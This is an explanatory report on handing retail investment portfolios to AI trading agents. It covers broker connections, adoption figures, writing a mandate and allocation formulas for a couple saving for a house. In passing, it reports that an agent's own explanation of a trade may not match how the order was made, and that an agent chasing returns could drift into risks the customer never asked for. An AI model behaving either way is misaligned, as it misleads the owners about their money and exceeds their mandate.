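# Delegating investment portfolios to AI agents: mandates, data bias and safeguards

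## What it means to hand a portfolio to an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads information, decides on steps and carries them out through software tools. In investing, the tools usually belong to a broker, the firm that holds a customer's money and shares and places orders on the market. With these tools, an agent can look up an account, search for prices or news, and buy and sell. Since spring 2026, several brokers for private customers have opened their systems to such agents. Some customers now give an agent discretionary authority, which is permission to trade for them without asking about each trade.

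In *Agents of change*, a speech she gave as deputy governor of the Bank of England, Sarah Breeden described three stages of AI development. Around 2020, AI systems produced content on request. From late 2024, developers trained them to reason through requests. Agents can now carry out whole sequences of actions. This last step is the biggest change for an investor, because an agent can buy a fund that a chatbot could only suggest.

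### From an instruction to a trade

Suppose a couple wants $60,000 for a house in eight years and can accept a fall of at most 15% in their portfolio's value along the way. They invest $530 a month, which will reach their goal if the money earns about 4% a year. After three years, they have roughly $20,000 in a share fund and a bond fund. They tell their AI agent to invest this month's $530 toward the house, keep the portfolio at about 60% shares and 40% bonds, and wait if there is a good reason to.

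The agent begins by reading the account. Robinhood, a US broker that works mainly through a phone app, opened a connection for agents in May 2026. A connected agent can see the account's value, buying power, positions, balances and order history, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Suppose the couple's agent finds $12,400 in shares, $7,600 in bonds and the new $530 in cash.

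The next step is retrieval, in which the agent searches for documents or data and gives some of them to the model. The couple's last clause requires this step because the model cannot judge whether there is a good reason to wait without outside information. The agent might look up fund prices, the date of the next central-bank meeting or a page of news. Information that the search misses can affect the decision only if the model learned it in training.

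The model then decides what to do with the deposit. Part of the decision is arithmetic. The bond target is 40% of $20,530, or $8,212, and the bonds are $612 short of that, so the whole deposit belongs in the bond fund. But whether an interest-rate decision next week is a "good reason" to hold back depends on how the model interprets that phrase. The model then outputs text, either a request to buy $530 of a named fund or a statement that the agent will wait.

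The software around the model turns a request to buy into an order and sends it to the broker. The broker checks that the account has the cash and, depending on the customer's settings, may wait for approval. It then passes the order to a trading firm or an exchange.

Finally, the couple get a report. Robinhood sends a phone notification for each trade and shows a live activity feed with profits and losses, according to The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card*. The agent may also add its own explanation. The feed records what happened to the money, but the explanation is generated text and may not match the process that led to the order.

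In this example the agent reaches the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use outside services. The broker runs a server that offers tools for tasks such as checking balances, looking up prices and placing orders. Each tool has a name, a written description and a set of inputs. The agent's program shows the list of tools to the model, the model picks one and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool and returns the result. Because MCP is a shared format, a customer can connect Claude, Anthropic's model, or Cursor, a programming tool, to the same brokerage account without anyone writing a separate link for each. MCP does not check whether an order is sensible, so any limit on what the agent may trade has to come from the broker or the agent's own program.

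### How this differs from a manager or a robo-adviser

Investors have long delegated trading. A human discretionary manager works from a mandate that records the client's goal, time horizon, acceptable loss, permitted assets and limits. Within that mandate, the manager trades on judgement, reports periodically and usually charges a percentage of the portfolio. The manager can read anything and can telephone the client when an instruction is unclear, but may have interests that differ from the client's. Jonathan Hall, then an outgoing member of the Bank of England committee that oversees financial stability, compared delegation to AI agents with older forms of delegation in a speech in November 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises his view that agents may mark a new age of delegation, but that delegation is old, and so is the risk that the delegate's aims differ from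 the client's.

A robo-adviser replaces the manager's judgement with fixed formulas. The customer fills in a questionnaire about income, time horizon and tolerance for loss. The software turns the answers into a score and uses it to choose one of a small number of ready-made fund portfolios. It then trades whenever the holdings drift too far from their targets. Two customers who give the same answers get the same portfolio, and the firm can work out in advance what the program will do. But the formulas ignore any fact the questionnaire leaves out. If both members of a couple work for the same chip maker, a robo-adviser may well put them into a fund full of chip stocks.

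An agent has some of the manager's latitude at a cost closer to that of software. The couple can tell it about the chip maker in a sentence. But it also has to interpret phrases that a formula couldn't use, such as "about 60%" and "a good reason", without an agreed definition. Like a manager facing the same vagueness, it can ask the couple what they mean, if its instructions and settings lead it to. It can also trade on a guess.

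An agent can also draw on any source its tools reach, while a robo-adviser's formulas take a fixed list of inputs. In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents inside its own app and paid data services for them to use, including weather forecasts, satellite images, social-media chatter and trackers of trading by members of Congress. Most cost $5 to $10 a month. The couple's plan needs none of these services, and a single $10 monthly subscription would cost them $120 a year, or 0.6% of a $20,000 account, whether or not it helped.

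An agent can also make different decisions from the same instruction, account and news, buying on one run and waiting on the next. This happens because a language model composes its answer piece by piece and commonly picks each piece at random from weighted possibilities. A change of model version or different search results add to the variation, so one sensible trade is weak evidence about what the agent will do next month.

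How much this matters depends on how much of the trading passes through the model. Some customers use the model to build a procedure that then handles most of the trading. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor in a Wall Street Journal article that the Hindustan Times carried, has an agent that searches data on options (contracts whose value depends on the later price of a share) for large, aggressive trades. It scores them and buys into the best one if it meets a list of criteria. The stricter the criteria, the more the agent resembles a robo-adviser whose formulas the customer wrote himself, though without the testing that a firm would do before selling it.

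### Whose goal the agent serves

People can share a financial goal jointly or in parallel. The couple share one account and are saving for one house, but they may disagree about how much risk to take, which raises the question of whose instruction counts. Thousands of strangers can also hold the same goal in parallel, each saving for a house through a separate account run by the same model. The risk is then that many accounts may make the same trade at about the same time.

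In the second sense, the agent shares its user's goal, meaning that its choices across the situations that come up serve the goal the user recorded, including the parts that limit gains. This describes the agent's behaviour and does not imply that a program wants a house. An agent that loses 40% of the couple's money has broken the mandate, even if it goes on to double what they started with.

An agent can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. If one partner writes all the instructions, the agent may follow that partner's wishes closely and fail the couple. Early users also tend to judge agents on a different goal. According to The Information, some Robinhood customers compare an agent's performance with their own or set several agents against one another. A contest for the highest return rewards the large bets that the couple's 15% limit is meant to prevent.

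### Six measures of a portfolio

An investor needs a few standard measures to tell whether an agent has served a goal. Most of the numbers below are based on the couple's $20,000 over one imaginary year. To keep the sums short, we assume that the couple deposits no new money and that bonds earn nothing.

| Term | Meaning | In numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Gain or loss over a period, as a share of the starting value | $20,000 becomes $21,400: 7% |
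| Volatility | How widely returns swing around their average, usually as a standard deviation | With an average of 5% and a volatility of 10%, about two years in three fall between −5% and 15% |
| Benchmark | A simple portfolio that serves as a comparison | A plain mix of 60% shares and 40% bonds earns 6%, so the account is one point ahead |
| Exposure | The part of a return explained by holding the market or a broad style such as growth stocks | Shares rise 10% and the account holds 70% in shares: 7 points |
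| Alpha | The part of a return left after exposures are taken out, used as a measure of skill | 7% − 7% = 0 |
| Drawdown | The fall from a portfolio's highest value to a later low | $22,000 drops to $18,700: 15% |

The couple's account beat its benchmark by one percentage point, but this isn't evidence of skill. The account had drifted to 70% in shares, and the extra return came from taking more risk while shares rose. For a single market, alpha is the account's return minus its market exposure times the market's return, which here is 7% − (0.7 × 10%) = 0. Analysts who suspect other influences, such as a lean toward growth stocks, subtract a further term for each. Even a positive alpha over one year may be luck.

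Drawdown is measured from the portfolio's peak, so the couple reached their 15% limit at the low of $18,700, even though they had lost only 6.5% of their starting money. The calculation has to leave out deposits, because paying in $530 a month while the market falls can make the loss look smaller than it is.

Reports of early success mostly give only returns. Ahrens told the newspaper that he had turned $3,000 into $8,000 over a few months, a return of 167% if he added no money. A single trade, two options on the chip maker Micron, earned more than 500%. Options magnify exposure to the underlying share, and chip stocks had soared that year, so skill or a large bet on a rising sector could explain these figures equally well. The figures also omit how far the account fell along the way.

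### What brokers offer, and how many people use it

The trading platform Moomoo began offering trading by AI agents in April 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article. Robinhood followed in late May. Semafor called Robinhood's launch the first of its kind for retail investors, although Moomoo's came earlier. Of the two, only Robinhood has published user counts.

Its May service was for people who already had an agent and knew how to connect it. At first the agent could trade only shares, but options followed within weeks. Customers had to move money into a ring-fenced account, a separate account that holds all the money the agent can trade.

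By early July, The Information reported, customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, or about one for every 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. By 29 September, Robinhood announced, the count had passed 150,000. The customer base had grown to roughly 29 million, so the share had doubled in under three months but was still only about one in 190.

These counts are a poor measure of how much trading people have handed over. Robinhood vice president Abhishek Fatehpuria told The Information in July that some customers seemed to use the accounts mainly for research. Most used them to experiment and kept their main account elsewhere.

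Robinhood says that agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, but some of those uses may only look up a price or a balance. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), an article in Fortune, incorrectly described this as agents "transacting" that often. Across 150,000 accounts, 30 million uses come to about 200 per account per day, which is plausible for lookups but unlikely for trades.

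Robinhood Agents, announced in September, are for customers with no technical knowledge. Inside the app, the customer names an agent, opens a dedicated account, chooses a model and gives instructions in plain English. In the demonstration Roberts saw, the available models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and the simplest example was an order to buy $200 of Ford stock. A feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a standing instruction around the clock, such as checking the market each morning and trading if certain conditions hold. Luna is free until the end of 2026, and customers pay for the other models by the amount of text they process.

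Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's customers would have access to the new service that week, but the company said more cautiously that it was "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". The 150,000 accounts therefore belong to the older service for outside agents. The new service also requires customers to approve each trade by default. Customers who keep this setting have an assistant that proposes trades, but they have not yet given it any discretion.

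Other firms offer something closer to Robinhood's first service. Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase as firms whose users can connect their own agents through MCP, and the Wall Street Journal article adds Webull. In that article, Neil McDonald, Moomoo's US chief executive, estimated that agents could carry out about 20% of his firm's trading volume by the end of the year. McDonald has a commercial interest in this forecast, and a few very active accounts can produce a lot of trading volume.

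Trading volume matters to brokers. Robinhood charges no commission on shares, but trading firms pay it for customers' orders, and trading made up most of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Information. The company presents its agents as part of a plan to become the leading place for active traders, but the couple's plan calls for about twelve trades a year. Robinhood already had an automated investing service for customers like them that manages portfolios for a small percentage fee. By late April the service had more than 285,000 customers and managed $1.6 billion, an average of about $5,600 each. In June the company began introducing customers to independent human advisers.

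Far more people are interested in AI agents than use them. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority's *FCA publishes landmark review into impact of AI on retail financial services* cites research in which a fifth of people, equivalent to 11 million adults, said they were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within pre-set goals. The review's survey covered more than 5,000 consumers in April 2026. Saying they were likely to use such AI did not commit respondents to doing so, and they also had concerns about trust and control. Asking AI for help is already common. The regulator found that four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used it in connection with investing, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

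### How far financial firms let agents decide

Financial firms use agents widely but rarely let them act alone. The best recent evidence is *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI in some form. Legal 500 reports that the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. Of those, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy.

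Firms are most reluctant to use agents where an agent's action would move money or bind a customer. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that a further 14% of firms planned to deploy agents within a year, but even counting such plans, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Firms were more willing to use them for coding, internal productivity and messages to customers. An earlier survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found agents at a smaller share of finance firms, 52%. According to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Breeden said in June that firms mostly used autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk operational tasks, but that this could change quickly.

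JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a summary of a Financial Times report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, 2026). People at such firms do not necessarily approve every order, however. Professional investors have used algorithms for many years to find signals and execute trades, sometimes within milliseconds.

The survey relies on what the participating firms reported about themselves, and its results cannot be generalized to the whole sector. The share of firms expecting agents to execute trades, below 10%, is also an imperfect measure of caution among traders, because a firm with no trading desk would expect none. Still, since the spring, private customers with a few thousand dollars have been able to let an agent execute trades, which very few of the surveyed firms expect to do. One likely reason is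 that a bank would be risking its clients' money and its own standing with regulators, while a customer experimenting with a ring-fenced account risks only the money in it. The couple's position is closer to the bank's, because their $20,000 is their house deposit.

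## Turning goals into a mandate

An AI agent, like a human manager, can work from a mandate, which here means the user's recorded instructions. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, Ferreira (2026) adds two features that matter for an agent that trades month after month. The person who grants a mandate can revoke it, and a mandate can remain in force beyond a single task. A standing mandate therefore has to cover when the agent should act, ask or do nothing, as well as what it may buy.

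The couple's first instruction, to keep about 60% in shares and wait if there was a good reason to, leaves out the sum, the date and the loss they can accept. An agent could follow it exactly and still exceed their 15% loss limit. If shares fell by 35% and bonds held their value, a portfolio with 60% in shares would lose 21%.

### The facts behind the goal

In the European Union, firms must collect facts about a client before they give investment advice or manage a portfolio. *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, gives examples: marital status, family, age, job security and any large coming expense, such as a property purchase. Marital status matters partly because a client may have no legal right to commit money that also belongs to a partner. These duties apply to firms, including robo-advisers.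 A customer who connects an outside agent to a broker may never be asked for these facts, and Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* treats every investment decision in the account as the customer's own, so the couple have to ask themselves these questions.

Some answers are easy. The couple want $60,000 and have five of the eight years left. They keep a separate cash reserve so that they don't have to sell shares in a bad month to fix a broken boiler. They have no credit-card debt. If they did, paying off a card that charges 20% would earn them a guaranteed 20%, and no portfolio has a guaranteed return that high. If they both worked for the chip maker mentioned earlier, their pay would already depend on the chip industry, so their savings should not depend on it more than a broad fund does.

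The acceptable loss is harder to specify. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of investment advice from language models, separates willingness to take risk from the capacity to bear it. Investors report their own willingness, but they overstate it when markets are rising and understate it after losses. Capacity depends on money and time. For the couple, a 15% loss today would be $3,000, which can be harmless because they could replace it with less than six months of deposits. Just before the purchase, 15% of $58,000 would be $8,700. Replacing that would take more than sixteen months of deposits and could delay the house by over a year.

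### How much to hold in shares

The economist Robert Merton published the standard rule for dividing money between shares and a safe asset in 1969:

w = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here w is the fraction of the portfolio in shares, μ is their expected yearly return and σ is their volatility. The return on the safe asset is r, so μ − r is the premium for taking risk. γ (gamma) measures how strongly the investor dislikes risk.

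The rule balances the expected return from holding shares, which rises in proportion to w, against a penalty for risk, which grows with the square of w. For an investor with a given γ, a mix is worth as much as a guaranteed return of r + w(μ − r) − ½γσ²w². This value is highest where a small increase in w adds as much to the expected return as it adds to the risk penalty, and solving for w at that point gives the rule.

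With a premium of 4%, a volatility of 16% and γ = 4, the share in stocks is 0.04 / (4 × 0.0256), or 39%. The result is sensitive to the premium, which nobody knows in advance. With a premium of 3%, the share falls to 29%.

Few people know their own γ, but a thought experiment gives a rough value. Suppose the couple's $20,000 is all they own and they face a coin toss to win or lose $2,000. Someone with γ = 3 would pay about $300 to avoid the toss, someone with γ = 4 about $400, and someone with γ = 6 nearly $600. One such question is a weak test. *GUIDE* (2026), which proposes using a language model to draw out investors' preferences, notes that a choice between two options yields little information per question and that errors at this stage make later decisions worse.

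The loss limit sets a separate ceiling on shares. If shares might fall by 35% while bonds hold steady, a 15% limit allows at most 0.15 / 0.35, or 43%, in shares. A 35% fall is not an extreme assumption. US shares fell by about a third in early 2020 and by more than half between 2007 and 2009, and a fall of half would lower the ceiling to 30%. If bonds also lost 10% while shares lost 35%, the ceiling would drop to 20%. A 43% ceiling would therefore keep the couple within their loss limit in a bad market, but not in the worst on record.

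Merton's rule also has no term for the purchase date, so it gives the same answer eight years or eight months before the couple buy the house. The rule applies to all of an investor's wealth, and the couple still expect to deposit $31,800. If they counted that as safe wealth, they would hold 39% of $51,800 in shares, which is slightly more than the whole account. But the deposits depend on two jobs at one company, so they may not be safe. The couple would do better to apply the rule to the account alone and reduce the percentage in shares as the date approaches.

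### When the partners disagree

Suppose one partner has γ = 3 and the other γ = 6. By Merton's rule, the bolder partner wants 52% in shares and the more cautious one wants 26%. At 52%, a 35% fall in shares would cut the portfolio by 18%, so the limit they agreed on excludes the bolder partner's first choice. They can only bargain over a shareholding between 26% and 43%.

The formula for the certain return also gives each partner's loss from a settlement, which is ½γσ² times the square of the difference between the settlement's mix and the partner's preferred mix. The table shows this loss in dollars a year on $20,000.

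| Settlement | In shares | Cost to bolder partner | Cost to cautious partner | Loss if shares fall 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder partner decides | 52% | $0 | $104 | 18% |
| Cautious partner decides | 26% | $52 | $0 | 9% |
| Average of the two shares | 39% | $13 | $26 | 14% |
| Average of the two γ values | 35% | $23 | $12 | 12% |
| Two pots of $10,000 | 52% and 26% | $13 | $26 | 14% overall |

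Too much risk hurts the cautious partner twice as much as too little hurts the bolder one. A portfolio with 52% in shares is worth no more to the cautious partner than one with no shares. This favors letting the cautious partner decide, but the house fund would then be expected to grow less. If bonds earn 2.5%, the fund's expected value is about $58,600 with 26% in shares and $59,700 with 39%. The couple could make up the difference by depositing another $17 a month.

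An average costs both partners little, because each partner's cost grows with the square of the gap between the chosen share and the one they prefer. But "take the average" is ambiguous. Averaging the two preferred shares gives 39%, while averaging the γ values gives 35%, which has the lowest combined cost in the table.

If the partners split the money into two equal pots and each runs one as they like, the household still holds 39% in shares. Because both pots pay for the same house, each partner bears the other's losses, and the costs are the same as for the average. The riskier pot would also break the 15% limit in a fall that would leave the whole account within it. Separate pots make more sense for separate goals, or if the partners agree in advance that whoever loses money will make up the shortfall.

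The couple also need a settlement they can keep to. According to Robinhood's *About joint investing*, both owners of a joint account can trade and transfer funds at any time, so either partner can undo the plan alone. This is most likely to happen after prices fall, when selling locks in the loss. That favours a settlement closer to what the cautious partner can tolerate. The 35% mix suits this couple because it leaves room for shares to rise a little before the account reaches the 43% ceiling.

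### A chain of delegation

Economists call a person who hands over a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. The couple are two principals who share one agent, an arrangement known as common agency. If a private bank's wealth manager uses AI, the arrangement is instead a chain, as Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026) describe in *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*. The client instructs the manager, who instructs the AI system, so the manager is both the client's agent and the AI system's principal.

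In their model, the AI system has no interests of its own and picks the best option according to the objective and facts it receives. A bad result can then have three causes: the client leaves something out, the manager translates the client's wishes badly, or the system fails to carry out its instructions. Testing the system can catch only the third.

The manager has interests, such as fees and staff time. Kurz and colleagues propose writing them down, because they will otherwise influence the result unseen, for example through the choice of services the manager offers. The system gets two outcome functions, one scoring each option for the client and the other scoring it for the manager. An option combines a portfolio with a way of delivering it, such as a standard or a specialist service.

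The system first removes every option that breaks the law or the mandate, and it withholds its recommendation if a required fact is missing. It then removes any option that would leave either the client or the manager worse off than under a reference service. From the remaining options, it picks the one with the highest value of λ × client score + (1 − λ) × manager score, where λ is a weight between 0 and 1.

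In one worked example, the first option scores 1 for the client and 0.5 for the manager, and the second scores 0.75 for the client and 1 for the manager. If λ, the weight on the client's score, is 0.5, the second option wins by 0.875 to 0.75. If λ is 0.75, the first wins by 0.875 to 0.8125. They tie when λ is two thirds. The weight decides whose preferred option wins, and a client who sees only the recommendation cannot tell which weight produced it.

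Even a visible weight can mislead when the scores it applies to use different units. The simulation that accompanies the model measures the client's score in units of 10% of the client's wealth and the manager's in units of 1%. A weight of 0.85 on the client therefore makes one euro for the manager count as much as 1.76 euros for the client.

The simulation uses eight cases: four invented clients, each with an original and a corrected version of a debt or other obligation. The researchers introduced different errors into the instructions and had a program optimise exactly as instructed. Leaving out what the client owed caused a cash shortage in two cases. Leaving out the manager's terms led to choices that needed more staff time than was available in two. Sending the wrong weight changed the choice in four, although each choice stayed within the rules.

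Even when the instructions were undamaged, the chosen weight led in six cases to a more expensive service than the one best for the client. This cost the client between €1,178 and €2,264 and earned the manager between €3,062 and €10,381. The researchers then replaced the assumed exchange rates and interest rates with those of 2022, when rates rose further than in their worst scenario. The floors did not protect the client against this because they were based on the original forecasts. On average, the client measure ended €77,967 below the reference service, which held cash, while the manager earned €8,816 more than under that service.

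Kurz and colleagues simulated all of this with invented clients, fees, weights and growth scenarios, so the euro amounts illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate what real clients lose. The reasoning about the chain does not depend on these numbers. The paper appeared in the journal of the institute where Kurz and Magg work, and access to its code and data is restricted.

The couple have no wealth manager, but the company behind their agent could take a similar place in the chain if its default settings favour its own revenue. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025), a market study by the US research group FinRegLab, raises this risk for financial agents in general. The couple would find it harder to question a weight hidden in default settings than one written into a contract.

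### How a mandate goes wrong

Vague wording is the most obvious weakness. *LLM-based Personalized Portfolio Recommender* (2025) describes a system that converts a remark such as "I prefer safer assets this month" into a change in the numbers that represent the user's risk preferences. A second program then trades on the new numbers. The remark gives only the direction of the change, so the model has to set the size.

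Even a question that sounds exact can have several correct answers. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) asked language models about Indian investment funds. One fund had returned 14.72% a year in the version sold directly to investors and 13.97% in the version sold through distributors. Both figures correctly answer "what did the fund return?" A model that gives one without saying which version it describes may be answering a different question from the one the user meant, a failure the researchers call frame collapse.

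In one test, a lookup tool gave the model a single, ambiguously named figure that was not the one the question asked for. Three models answered wrongly 96 times out of 126, compared with 7 out of 126 when the data included every candidate figure, clearly labelled. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, was wrong 38 times and mostly pointed out the gap or asked a question. The tests cover one country's funds and show how such errors arise, but they don't measure how often customers encounter them.

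The couple's own limit has this problem. "A fall of at most 15%" could be measured from the account's highest value (a drawdown), its starting value or the total they have paid in, so the mandate has to specify which.

A proxy goal is a simpler target that stands in for the real one. "Maximise return" is the usual example. It amounts to setting γ to zero in Merton's rule, which removes any upper limit on the recommended share in stocks. Without borrowing, the whole account would go into whatever asset has the highest expected return. If that were a broad share fund, a 35% fall would cost the couple $7,000. Quick and colleagues worry that an agent pursuing returns could drift toward riskier investments that the customer never asked for, though they present this as a possibility, not an observation.

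"Never lose money" fails in the other direction. In cash that earns nothing, the couple would end up with $51,800, which is $8,200 short.

Naming only the target sum is also dangerous, though less obviously. The plan needs a return of about 4% a year, which a mix with roughly 40% in shares might provide if bonds earn 2.5%. If the account falls by 15% to $17,000, reaching $60,000 on time would take about 6% a year, which would require nearly 90% in shares. An agent that pursues only the sum would therefore more than double the couple's risk just after a loss, so the mandate has to rule this out explicitly.

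A missing fact does more damage than a vague one, because intelligence cannot replace it. Kurz and colleagues illustrate this with an entrepreneur who has €4 million to invest and a payment due within a year. A portfolio with €1.2 million in ready money is best if the payment is €200,000, but only one with €2 million will do if the payment is €1.8 million. A system that does not know the amount receives the same information in both cases, so it has to ask or wait, because no fixed choice can be best in both.

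Models often fill the gap with an assumption instead. In another of Yadav and colleagues' tests, a customer wrote "I have been investing since 2021" without saying whether the money went in monthly or all at once. In all 81 answers that silently picked a reading, the model assumed a single lump sum. That would be wrong for the couple, who pay in every month. Models also have default attitudes to risk, which they may apply when a couple leave out their tolerance for loss. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that, on questionnaires about investing, GPT came out as moderately aggressive, Gemini as moderate and Llama as more conservative.

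How a fact is requested in the mandate also affects whether the agent looks it up. Yadav and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro tools for looking up a customer's profile. The model fetched the deciding fact in 1 of 10 runs when a tool's description merely mentioned it, and in all 10 when a required field or a one-line checklist required it. The researchers had picked this model because it failed in earlier trials, and two newer models fetched the fact unprompted every time. A checklist is still worth including because it adds only one line, although some models don't use a fact even after fetching it.

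The last problem is that a mandate can become outdated after everyone has agreed on the text. Quick and colleagues note that people may not update an agent when their goals change. The amount needed to meet a goal can also change while its wording stays the same. Kurz and colleagues give the example of someone with €1.2 million who owes 1.4 million Swiss francs. On 14 January 2015 the debt was worth €1.17 million. A day later the franc had risen sharply, and the same debt was worth €1.36 million. Rising house prices have the same effect more slowly. If prices rise by 4% a year for five years, a deposit that is $60,000 today will have to be about $73,000. An agent with the old instruction would report success at $60,000, leaving the couple about $13,000 short.

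### A mandate for the house account

The couple can write their mandate in ordinary language. In the simulation by Kurz and colleagues, AI agents instructed in professional prose made 32 out of 32 decisions correctly, as did agents given a formal description of the objective. All of them had complete rules and the same calculators, so the result doesn't support leaving the mandate's rules vague or incomplete.

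| Item | Instruction to the agent |
|---|---|
| Goal | Save $60,000 for a house in five years. We pay in $530 a month. If the account falls behind, tell us. Never take more risk to catch up. |
| Other money | Our emergency savings are elsewhere and are not yours to use. We have no card debt. We both work for a chip maker. |
| Permitted assets | The broad share fund and the bond fund we already hold, and cash. No single companies, sector funds, options or borrowing. |
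| Share in stocks | Aim for 35% and stay between 30% and 40%. Aim for 20% from two years before the purchase, with the same margin, and hold none in the final year. |
| Acceptable loss | 15% below the account's highest value, leaving out deposits. Report to us at 10%. At 15%, place no orders until we both reply. |
| Each month | Write down the date, the share in stocks and the fall from the highest value. Then put the deposit into whichever fund is further below its target. News and forecasts are not reasons to wait. |
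| Ask us both | Before any sale, when an instruction is unclear or conflicts with another, and when a fact you need is missing. |
| Review | This mandate ends after twelve months, or earlier if our jobs, our family, the date or the price of the house changes. Either of us can cancel it at any time. |

The first request under this mandate would be to sell shares. The account holds $12,400 in shares, and cutting them to 35% means moving about $5,200 into bonds. New deposits alone would take almost two years to bring shares down to even 40%. The couple should check the tax on any gains before they agree to the sale.

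They also have to accept a lower expected balance in exchange for less risk. With the planned reductions in shares, a 4% equity premium and a 2.5% return on bonds, the account is expected to reach about $58,300. Paying in $27 more each month would make up the shortfall. If shares fell 35% two years before the purchase, when the account holds about $43,000, they would lose around $3,000 instead of the $9,000 they would have lost with the original 60% in shares.

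Both partners should sign and date the text and keep a copy outside the chat. In a dispute, Robinhood's support team can compare a customer's instructions with what the agent did, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*. That comparison helps little if the instructions are scattered over months of conversation. The broker's controls or the agent's own program also need to enforce the written limits.

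## How the agent chooses a portfolio, and whether it uses the user's facts

A mandate's aim and limits have to be turned into percentages to hold in each investment. The couple's mandate already specifies these, with two named funds and a target of 35% in shares. An agent with a looser instruction, such as "invest this for a house in five years", needs another way to set the percentages. Developers have three main designs, which differ in how much they leave to the language model.

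### Three ways to set the weights

In the simplest design, the model sets the portfolio weights directly. The agent's program sends the model the user's facts and a list of permitted products. The model returns a percentage for each product it picks, usually with an explanation, and the program turns the percentages into orders. The model generates these percentages the same way it generates any other text, without a formula linking them to the user's facts, and it tends to produce round numbers. In *One Size Fits None*, Jillian Ross and Andrew Lo of MIT found that 89% to 100% of the percentages four GPT models produced without web search were multiples of five, although the instructions didn't require this.

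Rounding does little harm, since a portfolio with 35% in shares is nearly the same as one with 37%. Harder calculations are more of a problem. *Constructing a Portfolio Optimization Benchmark Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 9,500 questions that asked for the best portfolio under a stated objective. The models did fairly well when the objective was a single measure, such as the lowest variance. They had trouble with the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above the safe rate divided by volatility, because it depends on the returns, the volatilities and how the assets move together. Ordinary optimisation programs solve such problems routinely.

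Anyone can check whether a portfolio from this first design adds up to 100% and stays within the mandate, but it is much harder to check why the model chose it, because the explanation is generated text too.

In the second design, the model supplies views, such as a forecast of how much shares will earn, and a program called an optimiser uses a formula to find the best weights. Merton's rule from the previous section is a simple optimiser. With a volatility of 16% and a γ of 4.5, the average of the two partners' values, an expected premium of 4% puts 35% of the account in shares. Each percentage point in the forecast moves the shareholding by almost nine points. If the model raises its forecast to 6%, the rule gives 52%, and only the mandate's 40% ceiling stops the purchase.

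Designers therefore tend to limit how much the views affect the portfolio. The Black–Litterman model, a standard tool among professional investors, averages each view with a neutral starting estimate, weighting them by the confidence placed in each. If the 6% forecast gets a quarter of the weight and the original 4% gets the rest, the premium becomes 4.5% and the shareholding 39%. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) describes similar earlier work, in which bad advice does only gradual damage, but finds that systems using language models generally lack any layer that decides whether to invest on a view.

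This design leaves a record that the couple could check. They could write down "6%" and compare it with what shares later earned, or run the optimiser again with the same inputs and expect the same weights. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) gives another reason to split the work. In its experiment, models saw images unrelated to the payoff, then chose between a safe and a risky asset and separately estimated the probability that the risky asset was good. Cheerful images raised the share of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points but hardly changed the estimates, which stayed close to the correct ones. A formula that used only the estimates would have avoided most of that error.

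In the third design, the model carries out rules that someone else has written. The couple's mandate mostly works like this. Suppose they have sold the $5,200 of shares and prices haven't moved since, so the account holds $7,200 in shares and $13,330 in bonds when the next $530 arrives. The total is $21,060. Shares are $171 below their 35% target and bonds are $359 below theirs, so the whole deposit goes into bonds. Either partner can redo that sum in a minute, and any other order is an error. (Whether agents reliably follow written rules over many months is a matter for testing.)

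Private traders already use versions of this design. Angel Gutierrez, a full-time options trader, built an agent that scores contracts to determine when to sell, according to the Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times. Rules make orders easy to check, but they leave all the judgement to whoever wrote them, and an agent that follows a bad rule perfectly will still lose money.

### Teams of agents that debate

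Some developers divide the analysis among several agents and have them debate. *AlphaAgents* (Zhao, Garber and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that researchers at the asset manager BlackRock built on GPT-4o. One agent reads a company's financial reports, another reads news and analysts' ratings, and a third analyses prices and trading volumes. Each recommends buying or selling. If they disagree, a coordinating agent shares the analyses among them and gives each at least two turns, and the discussion continues until all agree. In one recorded debate, the agents weighed the cybersecurity company Zscaler's market position and rising share price against insider selling and operating losses, and decided to sell.

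A person can read the logs of such a debate and overrule the decision, but the evidence that debate improves the portfolio is weak. The test covered 15 technology stocks over four months in 2024, when technology shares were rising. The agents beat their benchmark when told to be risk-neutral and lagged behind it when told to be cautious. The researchers also tried a risk-seeking instruction but left out the results because they were so close to the risk-neutral ones. A user who picks "adventurous" from a menu may therefore get the same portfolio as one who picks "balanced".

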